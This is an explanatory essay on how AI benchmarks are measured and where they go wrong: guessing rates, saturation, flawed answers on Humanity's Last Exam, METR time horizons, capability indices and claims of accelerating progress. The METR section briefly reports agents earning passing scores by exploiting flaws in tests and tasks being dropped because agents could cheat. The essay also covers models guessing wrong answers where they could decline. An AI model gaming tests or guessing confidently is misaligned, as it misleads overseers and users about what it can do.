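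The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a rate of 50% gives wrong answers to only 20% of all questions. A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer almost everything. In an earlier round of tests by Artificial Analysis, a tiny model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

The firm's net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a guessing rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, a guessing rate of about 69%.

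On an ordinary test, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Training a model to do well on the first kind of test therefore rewards guessing, whatever the model's architecture. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test, even the best models scored slightly above zero. The top score reached 54 within a year, even though the firm had by then removed the questions that had become too easy.

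A high guessing rate is not a fixed property of language models, since the rates of leading models differ as widely as 4% and 69%. But these differences do not show that the problem is solved. Gemini 4 Argon was outside the top three on the net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right, and it may have declined some that it could have answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than any other model but gave wrong answers to most of the rest, so knowing more does not by itself stop a model from guessing.

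The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the questions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its own test and soon changed it to 2%. The same revision lowered the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%.

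## How benchmarks go out of date

Artificial Analysis had to remove questions from its test of factual knowledge because they had become too easy. Most benchmarks eventually have this problem. Designers pick items that current models often fail, since a test that every model passes cannot show which one is better. Developers then release better models, which solve the easier items first. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all solve so many of its items that their scores bunch together near the top and no longer distinguish them.

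Developers keep replacing the model that earned a score, and the benchmark gets worse at measuring each replacement.

### Why scores become less precise

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the decline with a simple model. A system's score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is a consistent bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. The lower the validity, the more the noise distorts the score. Every item adds to the validity:

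B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the difficulty of the item, c is the ability of the best models and ω is the item's weight. The function φ is highest when θ equals c and falls on either side, so an item is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. They all solve items that are much easier and fail items that are much harder. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have trained their models for it. B falls when c rises and the items stay the same, even if nobody tampers with the benchmark.

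Esposito and Zhang do not specify the shape of φ. A natural choice is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success on the logistic curve, because testing theorists use it to measure how informative an item is. The table applies it to an invented benchmark of 100 items, with 20 at each of difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, equal weights and no leaks.

| Ability of the best models | Average score | Validity, B | Share of B from the 20 hardest items | Noise, compared with ability 2 |
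|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4% | 3.5 | 1% | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 50% | 17.1 | 12% | 1 |
| 4 | 81% | 12.3 | 41% | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 96% | 3.5 | 59% | 4.8 times |
| 8 | 99.4% | 0.6 | 63% | 30 times |

The benchmark loses about 70% of its remaining validity as the average score rises from 81% to 96%. By then the 20 hardest items supply most of what is left, so a few mistakes in those items can decide which model comes first. The benchmark is just as imprecise at 4% as at 96%. (The last column may overstate the loss. In standard testing theory, noise grows with 1/√B, which would make it 2.2 times as large at 96%.)

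### How many benchmarks are saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow and statistical noise could explain the differences between them. They call it stagnated if the top models are tied at a lower level, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Matching human performance does not count as saturation, since models' scores can still differ above that level.

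Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. They divide by √n in the noise formula, instead of the usual n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

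The choice of formula greatly affects S. If the leader scores 90% and the fifth model 87% on 2,500 items, S is 0.80, which is high. With the usual formula, S would be almost zero, and the same benchmark would seem to separate the models very well. In a test by Akhtar and colleagues, switching to the usual formula barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories.

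They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks from developers' reports, widely cited papers and targeted searches. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them (48%), including 14 where it was very high. They also recorded each benchmark's features to see which were associated with saturation.

| Feature | What Akhtar and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five. This difference was not statistically significant. |
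| Number of items | Larger benchmarks were less saturated. |
| Authors of the items | Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. |
| Secret test items | No clear difference |
| Open answers or multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Items built from templates | No clear difference |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |
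| Known faults | More saturated, but also 21 months older on average |
| Citations | No clear link after allowing for age |

Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the features together. But the link with size comes partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of items. With the same scores of 90% and 87%, a benchmark of 100 items gets an index of 0.96 and one of 10,000 gets 0.64. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that keeping items secret does not help.

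Another limitation for forecasters is that the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models tied at 5% would count as highly saturated. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that models have nearly solved and others that they have barely started on. The finding that half of all benchmarks are saturated describes how well they rank today's models, not how many of the tasks AI has mastered.

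### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced an exam meant to be the last of its kind. Leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. The new exam collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts on subjects from category theory to the tail bones of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published a version of the paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

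When the best models still scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues wrote that a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible. This was a dynamic assessment. Scores on their own exam did not yet show a trend, so they based the judgment on how quickly models had gone from near zero to near perfect on earlier benchmarks. Six weeks after the deadline, the record was just short of 50%.

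The 8% was low largely because of how the questions were chosen. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, including o1, and could submit a short-answer question only if every model failed. Experts made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers and organisers cut these to the final 2,500. The 8% therefore mostly shows how often o1 succeeded on a second try at questions it had already got wrong. The models of the day had done much better on the experts' attempts as a whole, about four-fifths of which failed to stump them. A new model no better than o1 would probably have scored above 8%, so a little of the early rise in scores may not have been progress.

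The 74.2% also needs context, because tools can help a great deal and o1 had none. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard kept by one of the exam's makers, uses nearly the same method for every model. Its top score in November 2026 was 54.8%. The next five models scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, so close that the leaderboard ranks them all second. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives an index of 0.34 for the top five scores, so the exam still separated the best models fairly well in that set-up.

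### Faulty questions and leaked answers

No model should be able to reach 100% on this exam, because some of the official answers are wrong. The exam's makers hired students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of the questions, and estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers. A model that got every other question right but never matched a disputed answer would score about 85%.

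*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more faults. The team, from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. One faulty question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. The task was to say how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than always, because of small rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the second model would always accept the draft.

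The repairs raised the scores of seven leading models by 8 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. These two gains imply that Zhai and colleagues changed about a quarter of the questions in a way that affects the score. The order of the seven models stayed the same, so the faults had mainly distorted how good the models seemed overall. The team used AI models' answers as evidence of which questions were faulty, so the repairs may favour answers that models tend to give, even though human experts made the final decisions.

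The rule that models had to get each question wrong probably made the problem worse. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. The check would mark a correct solution to such a question as wrong, so nearly all 3,500 would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that did. Reviewers had to catch them later, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Any benchmark that keeps only the questions models get wrong runs this risk.

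Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. If a share z of the items has leaked, a model that remembers all the leaked answers and can solve a share k of new items will score z + (1 − z)k. With a fifth of the items leaked, models that can solve 40% and 60% of new items will score 52% and 68%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. Developers can inflate scores in a similar way without any leak by training models on questions in the same style.

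Some benchmarks contain both errors that lower scores and errors that raise them. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Scores also increasingly depended on how much of the relevant code the models had seen in training. Nobody can tell from the total score how far these errors cancel out.

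### Tests made for people

A test designed for people can mislead when it is given to an AI, even if its answers are correct and secret. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Davis points out that examiners take basic human abilities for granted and so have no reason to test them. If a person does well on a science exam, we can be fairly sure they also have common sense and know the everyday facts behind the questions. Davis argues that we cannot assume the same of a machine. His example is a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but cannot say whether it is possible to fold a watermelon.

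A machine may also pass by using clues that people would ignore. Davis describes a test in which programs had to decide whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Programs did quite well, and researchers took this as progress in understanding logic. Others then found that a program could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone. The paid workers who wrote those sentences had often made a contradiction by adding a word such as "not".

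Davis wrote in the days of GPT-3, and later models have made many of his examples out of date. But his argument about what can be inferred from a good score doesn't depend on those examples. It applies to any machine whose abilities don't go together the way human abilities do. The same argument applies to bad scores. A person who cannot do school arithmetic will not be able to prove theorems, but a machine's failure at something easy for people is much weaker evidence that it will fail at something hard for them.

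### Harder questions, new questions and old answers

The obvious remedy for saturation is to write harder questions. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider a benchmark "already dead" if the best model scores 80% at release, and they recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. They also report advice from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero. Such a benchmark should last longer, but it provides little information while scores remain near zero.

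Hard questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each question in the final set, not counting the cost of reviewing. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write and check it. They cite evidence from the recruitment platform micro1 that this kind of expert judgement is better paid. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on benchmarks, since a good one benefits the whole field and its maker captures only part of the value. They recommend public funding and a stock of secret questions, with open rules for writing and using them.

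Questions that are easy for people can still separate the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy prompts, such as one asking how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in single attempts. Kelly and colleagues then grouped the prompts into families of four related versions and required a model to succeed every time across a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% under this rule, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right about 89% of the time. The stricter rule still widened the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores from two points to twelve, though it measures how reliable models are rather than the hardest thing they can do.

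Another remedy is to keep replacing questions. Humanity's Last Exam has a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, whose September 2026 edition corrected errors and swapped some easy questions for harder ones from a reserve. It also has a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in the firm's October tests, so even the refined version does not have much room left for higher scores.

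Replacing a benchmark's questions breaks the trend that forecasters rely on. If the makers remove easy questions, every model's score falls, and new scores cannot be compared with old ones unless someone retests the old models. Capability indices are one way to connect the trends before and after the change. Private questions help detect leaks, but only if the people who hold them publish the results. Scale Labs has a private set for this purpose but does not currently report scores on it.

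Researchers have also tried to get more information out of questions that models already answer correctly. Two models may both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences predict how well models do on harder problems. The researchers took models from one half-year and found the items that the best three had all solved. An AI judge then compared pairs of solutions to those items, using only correct ones, with one from an earlier model and one from a model of the next half-year. From these comparisons the researchers estimated each new model's ability on the remaining items.

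For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with using only the saturated scores, which means the typical error fell by a little more than half. The comparison favors the method, because the saturated scores could not distinguish between the new models, and the researchers assigned each of them the average ability of the earlier models. Assuming that progress would continue could have produced a better baseline without examining any solutions. The gain was statistically significant in programming and cybersecurity, but not in mathematics or science.

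The method failed badly in early 2025, when it underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the logistic curve, an error of 2.5 units means predicting a 50% success rate when the true rate is 92%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the squared error. The judge had learned what good solutions look like from older models, which worked differently. The method therefore suits periods when new models resemble old ones, which are not the periods when forecasters most need help.

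### What a score allows a forecaster to say

A score of x% on a benchmark means that the model solved about x% of the items with the tools and scoring method used. If the answers have not leaked, a forecaster can also expect a similar score on new items written and selected in the same way. The 8% for o1 would be a very misleading guide to its score on questions selected differently, since o1 could answer many expert questions that never made it into the exam.

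A score of x% on a benchmark does not mean that the model can do x% of the work in a field. "Humanity's Last Exam" states that even a high score would show only expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, and would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. The questions marked wrong are not necessarily beyond the model either, because some have incorrect official answers and others might need only better elicitation.

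Forecasters also can't tell from one score when models will solve the remaining questions, but they may be able to from several scores on comparable tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.0% to 25.3%, 48.4% and then 74.2%. On the logistic curve, these gains equal about 1.4, 1.0 and 1.1 units of ability, though the set-ups differed. Another gain of 1.1 units would raise the score to about 90%. But if 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 85%. Scores could then level off while models kept improving at the same pace, and a forecaster who looked only at the scores would think that progress had stopped.

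## Measuring the rate of progress

METR, the research organisation whose data Ord used for his half-life model, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, because task length has no ceiling, unlike exam scores. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

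### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the five-step procedure.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For tasks without reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
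2. The agent tries each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Staff look for runs in which it got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and correct those scores.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ H − log₂ L))), where P is the chance of success, L is the human time for the task, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is H, the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.
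5. METR plots the horizons of successive record-holders against their release dates, on an axis where each doubling takes up the same space, and draws a straight line through them.

Step 3 uses the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. The straight line in step 5 means exponential growth,

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time.

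The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents usually finish several times faster. Combining small, separate tasks does not make a longer one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR did not fit an S-curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and METR points out that tiny differences in such data produce very different ceilings. The good fit therefore shows how fast the horizon has grown, but gives almost no indication of when the growth will slow.

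### Twelve months from Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Starting from that figure, the formula gives very different forecasts for a year later depending on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Forecast for late 2026 |
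|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, for models since 2019 | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | METR's January 2026 estimate, for models since 2023 | 33 hours |
| 3.6 months | Press account of METR's November 2026 results | 49 hours |
| 2.9 months | METR's January 2026 estimate, for models since 2024 | 84 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November 2026. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the 2.9-month trend was too high by a factor of two. The 4.3-month trend was the most accurate of those available in January. The 3.6-month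 figure was also close, but it was published with the result, so its closeness does not show that it was a good forecast.

The comparison is rough because METR used different tasks at the start and end of the period. In January it revised the horizon of Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes, which would raise the forecast based on a 4.3-month doubling time from 33 hours to 37. Still, a forecaster who had METR's data at the start of the year could have defended any forecast from 16 to 84 hours by choosing how far back to begin the trend. A more recent starting date shows a change of pace sooner but leaves fewer models to measure it with.

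*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also a tenfold rise each year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

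### The 50% bar

METR's 80% horizon goes some way to meet Marcus's complaint that we can learn little about reliability from a 50% success rate. For Opus 4.5 it was only 27 minutes. If the agent had a constant chance of error for each minute of human work, as Ord first proposed, the 80% horizon would have been

289 × (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) = 93 minutes.

The measured figure is less than a third of that. Even the curve Ord accepted later, with *k* at 0.6, gives 44 minutes.

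The horizon estimate for one model is too uncertain to show whether a single error rate per minute explains an agent's failures. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Repeated runs of the same tasks are better evidence. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64. Tasks that take people equally long evidently vary greatly in difficulty for a machine, and a single error rate per minute cannot account for that variation.

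The choice of curve matters even more at 99% reliability, the level a bank would want. If errors occurred at a constant rate, Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable on tasks of about four minutes. METR's logistic curve, extended from the 50% and 80% points, gives seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because, it says, measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

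If METR is right about that, Marcus's objection changes the date of a forecast more than its direction. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. At 4.3 months per doubling, models would need about 15 months to reach, at 80% reliability, the horizon Opus 4.5 had at 50%. They came close in much less time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. However, the 27-minute estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon may have been too low, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. For 99% reliability, the same calculation gives a wait of two years if the error rate is constant and four years if success follows the logistic curve. No data yet favour either assumption.

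### The people behind the hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived and its human sample "exceedingly small" and biased, drawn from METR's own peers. Programs score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR had already listed these differences from real work, as Witkin acknowledges, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. His objection to the human sample is harder to answer, because every figure on the chart depends on how long those people took.

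METR describes the people it timed as professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average, most of them from universities ranked in the world's top 100. They start each task with little background on it. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs in ordinary work.

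If all the human times are too long by the same factor *c*, every horizon is also too long by *c*, which changes H₀ but not the doubling time T. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

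If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in measuring it shifts the estimated date of a capability by about five months. Witkin's criticism therefore damages the claim that a model "can do five-hour tasks" much more than it damages the trend.

The trend is reliable only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks, which is uncertain. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. Estimated times could bias the trend in either direction. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimates for the other 26 are too long, the newest models look better than they should while older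 ones are unaffected, which makes the doubling time look too short.

METR has also measured time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the lengths of the horizons differ widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a horizon measured in software can't be assumed to hold in a field such as accounting.

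### How METR ran out of tasks

A time horizon measured in hours may have no maximum, but METR's set of tasks saturates like any other benchmark. Once an agent completes nearly all the tasks, the results put only a weak upper bound on its time horizon.

The original collection had 170 tasks, 14 of them eight hours or longer. Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, had 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions confused people, their scoring had errors, or agents could cheat on them. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12.

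The new tasks also changed METR's past estimates, which it revised for 14 of its 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper. The doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

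In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) writes that this one result did much to create an impression of accelerating progress, although the acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally either, but the estimate still led her to call her own recent forecast too conservative. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

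The November results used a new collection with much longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their report that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the cost of timing people grows as fast as the horizon. To time three experts on each of 50 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 150 weeks of skilled work, or about three years. If the horizon grows tenfold in the next year, the tasks needed to measure it will take ten weeks each. This makes it tempting to guess the times, but the guesses are already the weakest part of the data.

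### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Capability indices avoid human timings altogether. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method behind Epoch's index. Few models have taken the same tests, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once they saturate. The researchers get around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from all the scores at once. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

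score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the logistic curve.

An invented case shows how the formula connects two models that never took the same test. Let α be 1 for both benchmarks.

- An old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark, so its capability is one unit below the difficulty of that benchmark.
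- A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, two units above its difficulty, and 27% on a hard one, one unit below. The hard benchmark must therefore be three units harder than the easy one.
- A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, one unit above its difficulty and so four units above the easy one.

The new model is five units more capable than the old one. This comparison depends entirely on the middle model, so any error in its scores affects the estimates for the other models. If leaked answers had raised its score on the hard benchmark from 27% to 50%, that benchmark would look one unit easier and the new model's lead would shrink to four units. When dozens of benchmarks have many models in common, such errors partly cancel out, unless they all bias the results in the same direction.

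The zero and unit size of Epoch AI's general index are arbitrary. Lewis notes that Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled it to 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch's separate indices gave Astra 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a forecaster who relied on the general index would have picked the wrong leader in programming.

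The estimates do not depend on any assumption about how capability changes over time, but the forecast depends on steady progress, because it extends a straight line through the scores of the best models. That assumption will hold if the things that raised the scores, such as computing power and better training methods, keep contributing at the same rate, and if a point on the index keeps the same meaning as new benchmarks replace old ones.

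Epoch estimates that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, which matches METR's January figure for models since 2023, and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year.

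### Is there a scale for capability?

Lewis doubts that this agreement shows two measures confirming each other. He argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. Similarly, test scores can be used to rank models, but they don't by themselves show how far apart the models are.

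Distances on Epoch's index depend on the assumption of a logistic curve. The formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit on every benchmark with the same α, but other curves can fit the scores just as well. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem because the broad picture is similar with other curves. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to separate current models. If new benchmarks cover narrower and narrower ranges of ability, a slowdown could look like steady progress, and if the ranges widen, an acceleration could be hidden. Detecting either effect mathematically requires assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

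He makes a related argument about the time horizon, which rises roughly tenfold each time the total score on METR's tasks rises by a fixed amount. The horizon's exponential growth could therefore come from how human completion times spread out as tasks get harder, while the index for the same models rises linearly. If ability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, about seven hours in less than three months, would exceed all previous progress in AI, which few people would accept. Since both measures depend on scores from similar tests, a quirk of the tests could produce the same bend in both.

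Lewis is right that "twice as capable" has no clear meaning, but many forecasts don't depend on that phrase. "By the end of next year an agent will complete half of METR's 200-hour tasks" is about hours and a list of tasks, so it will be right or wrong whether or not hours are proportional to intelligence. METR's own claims are similarly limited. METR presents the horizon as a measure of how difficult the tasks in its collection are, and denies that a two-hour horizon means an AI can do any intellectual work that takes a person two hours. Lewis's objection is far stronger against claims about acceleration, because stretching the scale can turn a straight line into one that curves upward.

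### Did progress speed up after October 2025?

The most important claim of this kind came from METR in November 2026. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, training data and interviews with employees. They used Anthropic's version of the capability index, which includes the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

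Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several weaknesses that METR listed in this estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on others. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also allowed that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress up further.

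Evidence from outside Anthropic supports an acceleration, though not always such a large one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so use reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which tests models without external tools, though there was little early data for comparison. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% higher than Epoch's 14, and the two figures cover different periods. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's gain in the public record to the company catching up with the leaders, a gain it cannot repeat.

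The shape of the rise matters too. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He had always doubted that reading, and he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Including those models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well.

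A one-time jump in capabilities and a lasting increase in the rate of progress can look the same after one year but differ a lot after two. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year and the new one is 29, which are roughly the slopes on Anthropic's index. If the faster rate lasts, the index gains 58 points in two years. If the extra 14 points came from a single jump and the old rate then resumes, it gains 44. By Naam's rule of thumb, that 14-point difference is nearly three doublings of the time horizon.

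### AI or money?

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR does not think any of them could explain why it has lasted so long.

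If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Much of the forecast depends on how much of the increase comes from AI. Models that speed up research lead to better models, which speed it up further, so the pace could keep rising. Researchers call the extreme form of this loop recursive self-improvement. Acceleration from spending lasts only as long as the budget keeps growing fast enough.

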